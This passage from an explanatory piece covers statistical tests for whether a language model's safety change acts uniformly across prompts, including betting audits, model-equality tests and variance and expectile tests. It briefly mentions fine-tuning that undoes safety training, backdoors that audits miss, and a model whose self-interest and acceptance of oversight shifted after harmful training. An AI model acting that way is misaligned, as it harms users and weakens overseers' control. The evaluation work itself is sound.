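In a simplified version of the bet, responses are either harmful or harmless, and φ is always 0.2 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The wealth grows by 20% when only the old version's response is harmful (a win), shrinks by 20% when only the new version's is (a loss), and otherwise stays the same. Seventeen wins without a loss would take the wealth past 20. Under the equal shift, 13% of prompts produce a win and 8% a loss, so the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 500 prompts.

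A test for exact equality eventually detects even trivial changes, so Richter and colleagues add a tolerance parameter ε. They divide each betting score by exp(ε), which slightly reduces the bettor's wealth on every prompt. The wealth then tends to grow only if the distributions differ by more than ε. This difference is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages of φ that any permitted network could produce.

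### The toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues tested the audit on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on 50,000 unsafe responses to undo its safety training, and saved ten corrupted checkpoints along the way. The models continued texts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API, a classifier for online comments, scored the continuations for toxicity. For Llama 3, the Wasserstein distances between the corrupted checkpoints and the original ranged from 0.001 to 0.045.

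With α = 0.05 and up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect those further away. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, detection took longer but eventually reached the same rates, so an inconsistent judge slows this audit without invalidating it.

The test for false alarms compared each original model with itself under a different random seed. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but with only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm each, which would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 10%. The mathematical guarantee is a stronger reason to trust the audit.

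The same caution applies to the comparison with repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. In 24 runs per model, with a test after every 25 prompts up to 4,000, those tests gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs each for Llama 3 and Gemma and in none for Mistral. The betting audit gave false alarms in 4.2% of runs for Llama 3 and in none for the other two. The difference is in the direction expected from theory, but it amounts to three runs in total, too few to estimate the size of the problem well.

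In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues used the tolerance parameter. They trained five versions of Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code, and all five became more toxic on average. The audit flagged all five in every run at low tolerances, but less often as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, the audit raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two tolerances above that distance. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the audit.

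Choosing the tolerance is harder than these results suggest. Richter and colleagues used reference points, such as the distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings. But for some corrupted checkpoints, the estimated distance kept rising until the researchers had used every prompt in their collection, so a tolerance estimated from a few thousand prompts may be too low for an audit that uses more.

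The audit is also not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor, in which a hidden phrase triggers harmful behavior. An overall score can also miss changes that are less concentrated. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not move after training on harmful advice, although two of them, self-interest and acceptance of oversight, clearly shifted.

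### Harm that moves between prompts

Rejecting the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal is not evidence against a uniform shift. In the four-case example, the equal shift has a D of 0.80, which is tied for the largest. A test of whether the shift is uniform must first account for a shift of the whole distribution.

Tests on marginal distributions also give the same result for the equal shift and the swapped version, and they can miss a large change. Suppose a new version lowers harm from 0.60 to 0.10 on the 200 risky prompts and raises it from 0.10 to 0.60 on 200 others. The two distributions are identical, so all three distances are zero, even though harm changed by 0.50 on 400 prompts. Richter's audit would also miss this change, because its network receives the scores without the prompts.

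To detect such a change, the evaluator has to compare the versions prompt by prompt. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or abstaining. This helps find requests to inspect, but *RADE* notes that it misses changes in an answer's content when the type stays the same. The measure is also misleading if it uses only one random response per version for each prompt. In the four-case example, two copies of the old version would disagree about harm on 24% of prompts, while the old version and the equal-shift version would disagree on 21%, because the equal-shift version's responses to the safer prompts vary less.

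A better statistic is the average of the squared prompt-level effects, which equals V + τ̄². It is 0.10 for the exchange between 400 prompts and 0.0025 for the equal shift. The evaluator needs at least two responses per prompt from each version to subtract the sampling noise from the estimate. Because the statistic combines the effect variance V with the average effect, a value above zero shows that some prompts changed but does not show whether they changed by different amounts.

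### Tests on the text itself

An evaluator can also skip the judge and test whether two versions write the same text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) did this to find out whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were running the models Meta had released. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that compares only responses to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens (words or parts of words) match. Because they draw prompts at random separately for each source, they can validly shuffle the source labels across the whole pool.

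Gao and colleagues ran simulations in which five models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages. They compared each model with altered copies that ran at lower numerical precision or carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It detected the mildest reduction in precision much less often.

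Audits of 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 found that 11 differed from Meta's models. Each audit cost less than $1. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and included prompts from two safety benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

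Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on a small set of programming examples and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. After a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time. Safety training would probably alter ordinary text in the same way, so a test on text is almost certain to find a difference between the versions, and that result provides little information about harm.

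Differences in text also don't reliably predict differences in outcome. On a programming benchmark, the MMD between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs had very different text but nearly the same accuracy, often because both sources failed almost every task, but in different ways. Refusals could produce the same pattern. If one version starts its refusals with "I can't help" and the other with "I'm sorry, but I can't help", most tokens no longer line up, even though both refuse.

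This kernel can also miss real differences. An appendix to *Model Equality Testing* (2024) shows that the MMD computed with it depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. Two sources that match in these frequencies would therefore have an MMD of zero even if they produced different sentences. Similarly, two versions of a model can have the same score distribution even if different prompts are dangerous for each.

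*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents distribution-based perturbation analysis, which compares the meaning of responses rather than their wording, one prompt at a time. The method samples several responses before and after a change, and a separate model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then compares the similarities between pairs of original responses with the similarities between original and new responses. If the change made no difference, the two sets of similarities should look alike. A permutation test on the responses gives the p-value.

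In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a medical question. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles changed the responses significantly, but other roles, such as a comedian or a child, did in five of eight comparisons. Of the seven smaller models, only Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Gemma 2 9B's responses changed significantly under three of the medical roles and none of the others. Rauba and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and compared other models with GPT-4, which is closer to a comparison of versions. Only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1, differed significantly. The rest may still differ from GPT-4, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

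The choice of embedding matters as much as the choice of judge does for harm scores. Three of the eight roles had a significant effect with the embedding from the main experiment, whereas all eight did, including the doctor, with each of three alternatives. The child had the largest effect under all four embeddings, but for five of the roles, the choice of embedding determined whether the test detected a change.

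A test based on meaning can also fail to detect a change in harm. Two sets of instructions for making a dangerous substance may have almost identical embeddings even if only one contains the correct temperature.

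## What does a change in variance reveal?

If a safety change moves every prompt's score by the same amount, the spread of the scores stays the same, so an evaluator who finds a change in variance can rule out a uniform shift. Comparing variances doesn't require matching prompts between the versions, so it works when each version served different users, or when a developer published only averages and standard deviations (the square roots of the variances).

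### The variance identity

On every prompt, the new score is the old score plus the prompt-level effect τ. The variance of this sum is

Var(new) = Var(old) + V + 2 Cov(old, τ)

V is the effect variance. The covariance of the old score and the effect, Cov(old, τ), is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. It is negative if the effect tends to be lower where the old score was higher.

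Under a uniform shift, V is zero, and so is the covariance, because a constant doesn't vary with anything. The two variances are then equal. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, therefore take unequal variances as a sign that a treatment effect varies, but they warn that equal variances don't prove the opposite. The effect variance and the covariance term can cancel. In the four-case example, where the old variance is 0.04, they cancel exactly under the swapped version:

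| New version | Effect variance (V) | 2 Cov(old, τ) | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Concentrated | 0.0225 | −0.04 | 0.0225 |
| Mixed | 0.0385 | −0.07 | 0.0085 |
| Swapped | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

The swapped version has the largest effect variance of the four, yet a comparison of variances would pass it as uniform.

A fall in variance also gives some information about where the change acted. V is never negative, so the variance can fall only if the covariance is negative. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, 2017) credits this observation to Raudenbush and Bloom, who study education programs. For a harm score, a negative covariance means that the effect was, on the whole, more negative where the old score was higher.

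A fall in variance is good news in the concentrated and mixed cases, where the risky prompts improved most, but variance can also fall when average harm rises. Suppose harm stayed at 0.60 on the 200 risky prompts and rose from 0.10 to 0.30 on the other 800. The variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.0144, while average harm would rise from 0.20 to 0.36. The effect is "more negative" on the risky prompts only because their harm did not change while harm on the others rose by 0.20, so a fall in variance has to be read together with the average.

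A rise in variance doesn't show that the effect is positively associated with the old score. If 100 of the safer prompts went from 0.10 to 0.90 and nothing else changed, the variance would double to about 0.08, even though the covariance between the effect and the old score would be slightly negative. Ding and colleagues state that no test on the two distributions can establish a positive association.

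### Equal variances in drug trials

Psychiatrists have argued about how often we should expect the terms to cancel, because they want to know whether some patients respond better to a drug than others. *Heterogeneous treatment effects and homogeneous outcome variances*, a post on the statistics blog R Psychologist, quotes an argument from a 2019 meta-analysis of schizophrenia trials by Winkelbeiner and colleagues. They argued that patients on the drug and patients on placebo share the same ordinary sources of variation. If the drug's effect also differs between patients, that adds another source, so outcomes should vary more in the drug group. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) makes the same comparison for antidepressants.

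R Psychologist accepts that equal variances would be a strange coincidence if the drug's varying effect were a separate component added to the other sources of variation. The correlation between the effect and the untreated outcome would have to be exactly −½ times the ratio of the effect's standard deviation to the untreated outcome's. But a drug may instead act on something that already makes symptoms vary. That factor then varies in both groups, and the drug changes which patients have more of it and which have less, so the variances stay equal without any coincidence.

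The post gives an example based on depression trials. Scores have a standard deviation of 8 points in both groups, and the drug lowers them by 2 points on average. A quarter of the variance comes from one underlying cause, and a patient's level of that cause with the drug has a correlation of 0.5 with the level without the drug. The effects on individual patients then have a standard deviation of 4 points, twice the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about 23% of patients improve by more than 5 points and about 31% get worse, even though both groups have the same variance.

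Changing the assumed correlation can reverse a conclusion. According to *Understanding variability*, an article on comparing variances across trials, McCutcheon and colleagues first reported that patients on antipsychotics varied less in their response than patients on placebo. They later reanalyzed the same 17,202 people and found that patients on the drugs varied more. Their original analysis had assumed that the effects of drug and placebo were positively correlated, but more detailed data showed a negative correlation.

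*On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* uses a form of the variance identity to calculate how much the treatment effect could vary for a given ratio of variances. If the variances are equal, the standard deviation of the effect is either zero or −2ρ times the standard deviation of the placebo outcome, where ρ is the correlation between the placebo outcome and the effect. With the article's placebo standard deviation of 7.7 points and a modest correlation of −0.3, the standard deviation of the effect could be 4.6 points.

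Safety training probably resembles a drug that acts on an existing cause, because the old version already has some way of recognizing dangerous requests but misses some. Retraining may change which requests it misses without changing the number much. The swapped version is an extreme example, with a correlation of −0.79 between the old score and the effect. Equal variances are therefore weak evidence that a safety change was uniform.

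### The trap with yes-or-no scores

The discussion above concerns the variance of prompt-level scores. Many evaluations instead collect only one yes-or-no response per prompt, and the variance of those responses is always μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average harm. When average harm falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.1275 for all four new versions.

An evaluator who applied the variance identity to these responses would reject a uniform shift in all four cases, including the one where the shift was uniform. A larger test set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The evaluator could also miss an uneven change, because a change that doesn't affect the average doesn't affect this variance either.

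More responses per prompt shrink the sampling noise and reduce the problem gradually:

| Responses per prompt | Old version | Equal shift | Concentrated | Mixed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| Exact scores | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.040 |

Even with ten responses per prompt, the equal shift seems to reduce the variance by about 6%. This is small compared with the fall in the concentrated case, but it would be statistically significant with enough prompts. The evaluator should estimate the sampling noise for each version and subtract it before comparing the variances. Using the same number of responses for both versions isn't enough, because sampling noise is greater for a prompt with a harm probability of 0.55 than for one at 0.05.

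### Testing the ratio of two variances

Scores from two samples of prompts will have slightly different variances by chance. The classical check is the F test, which divides one sample variance by the other and compares the ratio with the values that chance would produce if the scores followed a normal distribution. Harm scores rarely do, and Ding and colleagues show that the F test can give badly misleading results when scores aren't normally distributed, however large the samples are.

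A sample variance depends heavily on extreme scores, and kurtosis measures how much they contribute. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. In a sample of N scores with kurtosis κ, the logarithm of the sample variance has a variance of about (κ − 1)/N. The F test in effect always uses 2/N, the value for a normal distribution.

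For the old version in the four-case example, κ is 3.25, so the F test would be nearly right. But suppose 1% of prompts score 0.60 and the rest score 0.10, which makes κ 98. With 1,000 prompts per version, the standard error of the difference in log variances is then 0.44, but the F test uses 0.063. If we compared two separate samples from this distribution, the F test would falsely indicate a difference about three times in four. If half the prompts always led to harmful responses and the other half never did, κ would be 1, and the F test would miss real differences.

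Ding and colleagues correct the test by estimating the kurtosis of both groups:

z = (ln s²_new − ln s²_old) / √((κ_new − 1)/N_new + (κ_old − 1)/N_old)

Here s² is a sample variance. In large samples with equal true variances, z follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The correction requires only a finite fourth moment, which scores between 0 and 1 always have. The R package hettx provides this test as *variance_ratio_test* (2026).

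If the evaluator knew the prompts' scores exactly and tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000 prompts, z would typically be about −6 for the concentrated version and −19 for the mixed one. It would be around zero for the equal shift and the swapped version. The corrected test needs larger samples when harms are rare. In the 1% example, 1,000 prompts would include only about ten risky ones, and both the variance and the estimated kurtosis would depend on those ten.

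Ding and colleagues test for a fall in variance with a one-sided version of the test, which is significant at the 5% level when z is below −1.64. They also extend the test to effects that differ between known groups. For example, an evaluator could subtract each topic's average effect from the new scores before comparing variances. If the adjusted scores still have a lower variance than the old scores, the effects also varied within topics, and this remaining variation was negatively associated with the old scores.

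The formula for z treats the two samples as independent, so it usually overstates the standard error when both versions answered the same prompts. Resampling prompts while keeping each prompt's two scores together gives a more accurate standard error. An evaluator can also estimate the effect variance directly from the paired scores, which is far more informative than comparing the two versions' variances.

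### When identical treatments seem to have varying effects

*Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (Boileau, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem with the idea of a constant effect. Strictly, an effect is constant only if treatment changes every patient's outcome by the same amount, so any chance variation in a patient's outcome must be identical under treatment and control. Two equivalent treatments don't meet this definition if the outcome under each has its own independent noise.

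Even two copies of the same language model often give different results on the same prompt. If we compare single responses, the "effect" of replacing the model with its own copy is −1 on some prompts, 0 on others and +1 on the rest. Prompt-level scores avoid this problem.

Boileau and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call second-moment homogeneity. They split each outcome into a part that recorded features, such as age, can predict and a leftover part. The hypothesis has two conditions:

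- The average effect is the same for every combination of recorded features.
- The leftover part has the same variance under both treatments, averaged over patients.

Independent noise is therefore acceptable as long as its average size doesn't change. If the two outcome variances differ, at least one condition must be false. Boileau and colleagues measure the change in variance by the difference between the standard deviations, which has the same units as the outcome, or by the ratio of the variances.

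The hypothesis can also hold when effects vary for unrecorded reasons, provided the leftover variance stays the same. If an evaluator recorded only the topic of each prompt, and every topic had the same mix of prompts, the swapped version would satisfy both conditions. Boileau and colleagues argue that such hidden variation has no practical use in the clinic, since a doctor can't choose a treatment based on a trait that nobody recorded. That argument is much weaker for a fixed set of prompts, because an evaluator can run them again and find the ones that became dangerous.

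Yes-or-no responses are a problem here too. Under the equal shift, every prompt improves by the same amount, but the average leftover variance falls from 0.12 to 0.0875, so the second condition fails even if the recorded features identify every prompt. Boileau and colleagues developed their method for continuous outcomes and leave other types to future work. In a safety evaluation, the method would suit finely graded severity scores, or averages over many responses, much better than single harm labels.

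### What the estimators need

The main advantage of this approach is that it can detect varying effects without data on what makes them vary, but the two groups must be comparable. Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to the outcomes they would have under either treatment, and every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving either one. Random assignment meets both requirements, so a developer who randomly routes users to the old or new version could rely on it. A developer who lets users choose would need to record everything that affects both their choice and the harm.

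The estimators combine a model of who receives which treatment with models that predict the outcome and its square. They are doubly robust, meaning they converge on the correct answer if either the treatment model or both outcome models are correct. In a randomized trial the treatment probabilities are known, so poor outcome models make the estimates less precise but don't invalidate the test.

Boileau and colleagues compared their tests with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies with people's recorded features. In their simulated trials, a hidden trait determined whether the treatment raised or lowered the outcome by 2. When the data recorded the trait correctly, the causal forest outperformed their tests in samples of fewer than 500. When random values replaced the trait, the causal forest detected almost nothing, while three of the four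 variance estimators detected the variation more than 80% of the time with 250 patients.

This simulation is about as favorable to a variance test as possible because the hidden trait had no connection to the outcome without treatment. The covariance was therefore zero, and the treatment doubled the variance from 4 to 8. If the trait had also affected the untreated outcome, the variance could have stayed at 4 even though treatment effects varied just as much. Boileau and colleagues acknowledge that such cancellations can happen but expect them to be uncommon. R Psychologist's example gives a reason to doubt that they are uncommon when a treatment changes an existing cause of the outcome.

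They also applied the method to two trials of body cooling after cardiac arrest, neither of which had found an average difference in survival. In the smaller trial, of 950 patients, the standard deviations of survival time differed by 3.9 days (95% confidence interval −10 to 18 days). In the larger trial, of 1,900 patients, they differed by 0.87 days (0.22 to 1.51 days). Boileau and colleagues suggest that the smaller trial's result may have been inconclusive because of its sample size. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller trial's standard error was 21 times the larger trial's, and halving a sample normally increases the standard error by a factor of only about 1.4.

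The standard deviations differed only slightly in the larger trial, and other analyses found no patient traits associated with the effect. The researchers conclude that patients respond differently, but probably not enough to change treatment. The small difference in standard deviations adds little support to the claim that treatment needn't change, because variances can be equal or almost equal even when the effect varies greatly between patients.

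### Floors, filters and judges

Even when the variance of the true scores has fallen, the cause may just be a lower average, because harm can't fall below zero and scores bunch together as the average falls. The variance of scores between 0 and 1 with average μ can't exceed μ(1 − μ). If a new version brought average harm below about 0.042 in the four-case example, its variance would have to be lower than the old 0.04, however the developer had lowered the average.

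Ding and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a study of Connecticut's Jobs First welfare program, where roughly half the participants had no earnings. A constant effect would mean that the program changed everyone's earnings by the same number of dollars, including those of people who had none, which they call nonsensical. A test of that hypothesis is still valid, but we learn little from rejecting it. The same is true of testing for an equal drop in harm across a test set where the old version almost never causes any.

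The earlier example of a filter that blocks a quarter of harmful responses on every prompt would lower the average to 0.15 and the variance to 0.0225, exactly as in the concentrated case, although the effect variance would be only a ninth as large. The averages and variances of the two versions are therefore not enough to tell a filter that works equally well everywhere from a repair that missed half the risky prompts. The full distributions show the difference, since no prompt scores above 0.45 with the filter, while 100 prompts still score 0.60 in the concentrated case.

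The model's settings can also change the variance. Wang found that a lower temperature moves variance from within questions to between them. If a release has both new safety training and a lower temperature, its scores could therefore be more widely spread because of the temperature alone. Testing the old version at the new temperature would separate the two causes.

A judge can change the measured variance even if the model's behavior stays the same. The variance of the measured scores is (h − f)² times the real variance, where h and f are the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the judge labels harmful. In the earlier example, where the judge missed some of the new version's harm because of its careful tone, the measured variance would fall from 0.026 to 0.012. A variance ratio test would then give strong evidence of an uneven safety improvement, even though there was no improvement.

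## Is the change more than a uniform shift of the whole distribution?

A uniform shift preserves not only the variance of the scores but the whole shape of their distribution. The shift hypothesis is that, for some constant c,

F_new(x) = F_old(x − c) for every score x

where F(x) is the share of prompts that score x or less. The evaluator doesn't know c, so the test has to allow for any value.

In the four-case example, c is −0.05 for the equal shift. Adding 0.05 back to every new score reduces the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two distributions, from 0.80 to zero for the equal shift. The statistic rises from 0.10 to 0.80 for the concentrated version and from 0.20 to 0.80 for the mixed version. It is also zero for the swapped version, because swapping the dangerous prompts doesn't change the distribution's shape.

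Lu and Song (2026) note in *Tuning-Free Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity via Expectile Processes* that rejecting the shift hypothesis rules out equal effects, but failing to reject it does not show that the effects are equal. Large, varying effects could leave the distribution's shape unchanged if retraining only changes which dangerous requests a model misses, although Ding and colleagues find it hard to imagine a practical situation in which such effects would not alter the shape.

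### Why subtracting the average difference is not enough

To test whether the change is more than a uniform shift, an evaluator can estimate the shift c as the difference between the averages, subtract it from the new scores, and compare the shapes of the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The standard threshold for this test doesn't apply, however, because it assumes that the evaluator knew c beforehand instead of estimating it from the same scores.

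Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 2,000 prompts, 400 of them risky, to the old version or the equal-shift version. By chance, the old version gets 205 risky prompts and the new one gets 195. The difference between the averages is then −0.055 instead of −0.05. Adding 0.055 to the new scores to correct for this difference makes them 0.105 and 0.605, while the old scores are 0.10 and 0.60. Between 0.10 and 0.105, the gap between the cumulative distributions is almost 0.80. The 5% threshold is about 0.06, so the test would firmly reject the hypothesis of a uniform shift even though the shift was uniform.

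This difficulty is called the Durbin problem, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. *Permutation test for heterogeneous treatment effects with a nuisance parameter* (Chung and Olivares, 2021) shows that a permutation test that ignores the error in c also has the wrong false-alarm rate, even in very large samples.

Matching the averages cancels some of the chance difference between two samples, which makes the test too cautious. But if a few extreme scores make the average imprecise, a small misalignment creates a large gap between the distributions where most of the scores lie, which can cause false positives. The second problem is more likely for harm scores, since a few risky prompts often account for much of the average.

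### Testing every plausible shift

Ding and colleagues solve the problem by testing many values of c instead of relying on one estimate. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate the average effect and a very wide confidence interval for it, such as 99.9%. The chance that the interval misses the true value is γ, here 0.001.
2. Choose a candidate value of c from the interval.
3. Fill in the score each prompt would have received from the other version if c were correct. With c = −0.05, a prompt that scored 0.30 under the old version would have scored 0.25 under the new one, and a prompt that scored 0.30 under the new version would have scored 0.35 under the old one.
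4. Randomly reassign the prompts to the two versions, look up the scores they would have received, and calculate the test statistic, including a fresh estimate of the shift. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value for this candidate is the share of reassignments with a statistic at least as large as the real one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 across the interval, take the largest p-value, and add γ.

If the shift hypothesis is true for every prompt, the p-value for the true c is valid. The largest p-value over the interval is at least as large whenever the interval contains the true c, and adding γ covers the small chance that it doesn't. The method works with any test statistic and any sample size, and the reassignments can follow whatever randomization the experiment used.

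In one simulation with 200 cases and a constant effect, the p-value was 0.09 at the estimated shift, 0.16 at the true shift and 0.17 by the full method. Taking the largest p-value therefore cost very little. Over 5,000 simulations per setting, again with a constant effect, Ding and colleagues found these false-alarm rates for tests at the 5% level:

| Method | Normal, 100 cases | Normal, 1,000 cases | Log-normal, 100 cases | Log-normal, 1,000 cases |
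|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test after subtracting the average difference | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.2% | 44.7% |
| Randomization test at the estimated shift only | 4.5% | 5.1% | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| Largest p-value over the interval, plus γ | 1.9% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Log-normal outcomes are mostly small, with a few very large values. The standard test got worse with more data, while the full method never exceeded 5%. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) also takes the largest p-value over possible shifts, but uses machine learning to construct the test statistic.

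### What the Head Start test found

Ding and colleagues applied their method to Head Start, a US preschool program that serves about 900,000 children a year. A national study had randomly offered places to some children and found average gains in cognitive and social skills. In their reanalysis, they compared the vocabulary scores of 2,238 children in the treatment group and 1,348 in the control group, and reassigned children only within their own Head Start center.

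A test of whether the effect was the same for every child gave a p-value of 0.033. It fell to 0.005 when the researchers adjusted for the children's earlier scores and family background. They then allowed the effect to differ by age, by whether the child was learning two languages, and by whether the child had started with weak academic skills. The p-value was then 0.003, so these groups did not account for all the variation.

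The researchers conclude that policymakers should not base key decisions on the average alone. The test gives good evidence that the effect varied, but a small p-value doesn't show how much it varied or which children benefited. Justifying a different policy would require a separate estimate of the size of the variation.

The same extension can test whether a safety change has a constant effect within each topic. In a simulation with two groups, each with its own constant effect, the method rejected a single constant for everyone (p < 0.005) but not a separate constant for each group (p = 0.46). If a safety evaluation gave the second result, differences between topics could be enough to explain the uneven change, although a swap within topics could also produce it.

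Adjusting for other variables can hide the variation the test is meant to detect. In *detect_idiosyncratic() Tutorial*, Bertling, Ding and colleagues fit one regression to the treatment and control groups together, without letting the effect vary. The regression spread the varying effect over both groups, so the adjusted distributions lined up even though the effects differed. *Fisherian and Neymanian Methods for Detecting and Measuring Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and colleagues, 2026), the manual for the R package hettx, therefore recommends fitting the regression to the control group only. The Head Start analysis used the older, pooled adjustment, which could have hidden variation but could not have produced false alarms, because the randomization test is valid with any statistic.

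### Tests based on expectiles

The randomization method is slow. By default, hettx tries 151 candidate shifts with 500 reassignments each. Lu and Song propose a faster test based on expectiles, which generalize the average in the way that percentiles generalize the median. The average is the point where the total distance to the scores above it equals the total distance to the scores below it. The expectile e at level q gives these distances different weights:

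q × average of (score − e) above e = (1 − q) × average of (e − score) below e

Both averages include every prompt, and prompts on the other side of e count as zero. The expectile is the ordinary average at q = 0.5 and moves toward the highest scores as q increases.

Under a uniform shift, every expectile changes by the same amount. In the concentrated case, the expectile falls by 0.007 at level 0.1, by 0.05 at level 0.5 and by 0.096 at level 0.9, so the change is not uniform. The test subtracts the change in the average, which is the expectile at level 0.5, from the change at every other level and measures how far the resulting curve is from zero. One version of the test uses the largest deviation, and the other adds up the squared deviations.

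To estimate how large a deviation could arise by chance, Lu and Song calculate how much each observation contributes to the curve, including its effect on the estimated shift. They then multiply these contributions by random weights that average zero, add them up, and repeat. Because each repetition reuses the same contributions, four variants of the test together took 0.06 seconds with 800 observations, compared with 24 seconds for the randomization method. The expectile test also doesn't require estimating the density of the scores, unlike percentile tests such as the one in Chung and Olivares (2025), *Quantile‐Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*.

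The disadvantage is that the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only in large samples. It reached 8.8% with 100 log-normal outcomes, but stayed between 3.8% and 6.5% with 200 or more observations.

Neither method is always better at detecting uneven effects. When the treatment made normally distributed outcomes 20% more spread out, the expectile tests detected it at least 93% of the time with 800 observations, and the randomization method detected it 54% of the time. When the treatment made log-normal outcomes 50% more spread out, the randomization method detected it 95% of the time and the expectile tests between 58% and 92%. But when the outcomes had a sharp peak at one value, the randomization method detected the same increase only 6% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the expectile tests. Harm scores are often skewed and sharply peaked, so simulating data like one's own before choosing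 a method would be sensible.

### The water-use experiment

Lu and Song applied their tests to an experiment in which a water utility near Atlanta sent messages to households in 2007. One group received water-saving tips, a second also received an appeal to save water, and a third received both plus a comparison of their water use with that of other households. Each group had about 11,700 households, and 71,643 others received nothing. For the version of the test that uses the largest deviation, the p-values were:

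| Message | Basic test | Studentized | Studentized, with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Tips and appeal | 0.49 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| Tips, appeal and comparison | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Studentization divides the deviation at each level by its standard error, so the noisiest levels don't dominate the test. Adjusting for the covariates, which were each household's water use in two earlier periods, removed some of the chance differences between the groups and reduced the variance of the curve by roughly 43–47%. In a safety evaluation, each prompt's score under an earlier model could serve as the covariate.

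The comparison with other households clearly did more than shift the whole distribution uniformly. It reduced water use more at the top of the distribution, narrowing the gap between the 0.1 and 0.9 expectiles by about 3,100 gallons.

The result for the appeal is harder to interpret. Studentization and covariates can make a test more sensitive, so the lower p-values may reflect a real effect that the basic test missed. But Lu and Song ran eight variants for each message, and only two gave a p-value below 0.05 here. Multiplying the smallest p-value by eight gives about 0.10, though that is a strict correction for variants this similar. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. An evaluator should choose one variant before seeing the results.

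### Did the worst prompts improve?

Percentiles are easier to interpret than expectiles, and under a uniform shift they also all change by the same amount. Suppose the 90th percentile of harm falls from 0.60 to 0.55. We can conclude that harm fell by 0.05 on the prompts that used to be the worst only if we assume that prompts keep their ranks, which is called rank invariance.

The swapped version breaks this assumption. Harm fell by 0.55 on the old risky prompts, but 200 other prompts took their places. The 90th percentile of harm fell by the same 0.05, while the 90th percentile of the prompt-level effects is +0.45. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) develops tests for percentiles of the individual effects, which are the ones needed to find out how many prompts became more dangerous.

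The average squared difference between matching percentiles is still a lower bound on the average squared effect, a standard result given in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022). In the swapped case, these averages are 0.0025 and 0.1025, so the bound is correct but almost useless.

A weaker assumption, rank similarity, allows ranks to change by chance but not systematically. *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2020) calls it reasonable in many settings but "not innocuous". In a study of retirement saving, for example, employer matching of workers' contributions could violate it. Safety training probably violates it too, because developers target known failures, which systematically changes the ranks of those prompts. If both versions answered the same prompts, the evaluator can check whether the prompts that ranked worst in the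 old version also rank worst in the new one.

### Floors, ties and coarse scores

Harm scores often violate the shift hypothesis simply because they can't fall below zero. Suppose 800 prompts never draw a harmful response and 200 do so 60% of the time. The new version lowers harm by 0.05 wherever it can, so the 200 prompts fall to 0.55, the rest stay at zero, and average harm falls by 0.01. After we add 0.01 to the new scores, 800 of them are at 0.01 instead of zero, and the gap between the distributions is 0.80. A shift test would reject the hypothesis because of this limit alone. Refusal rates have the same problem at the top, where a rate of 0.98 can't rise by 0.05.

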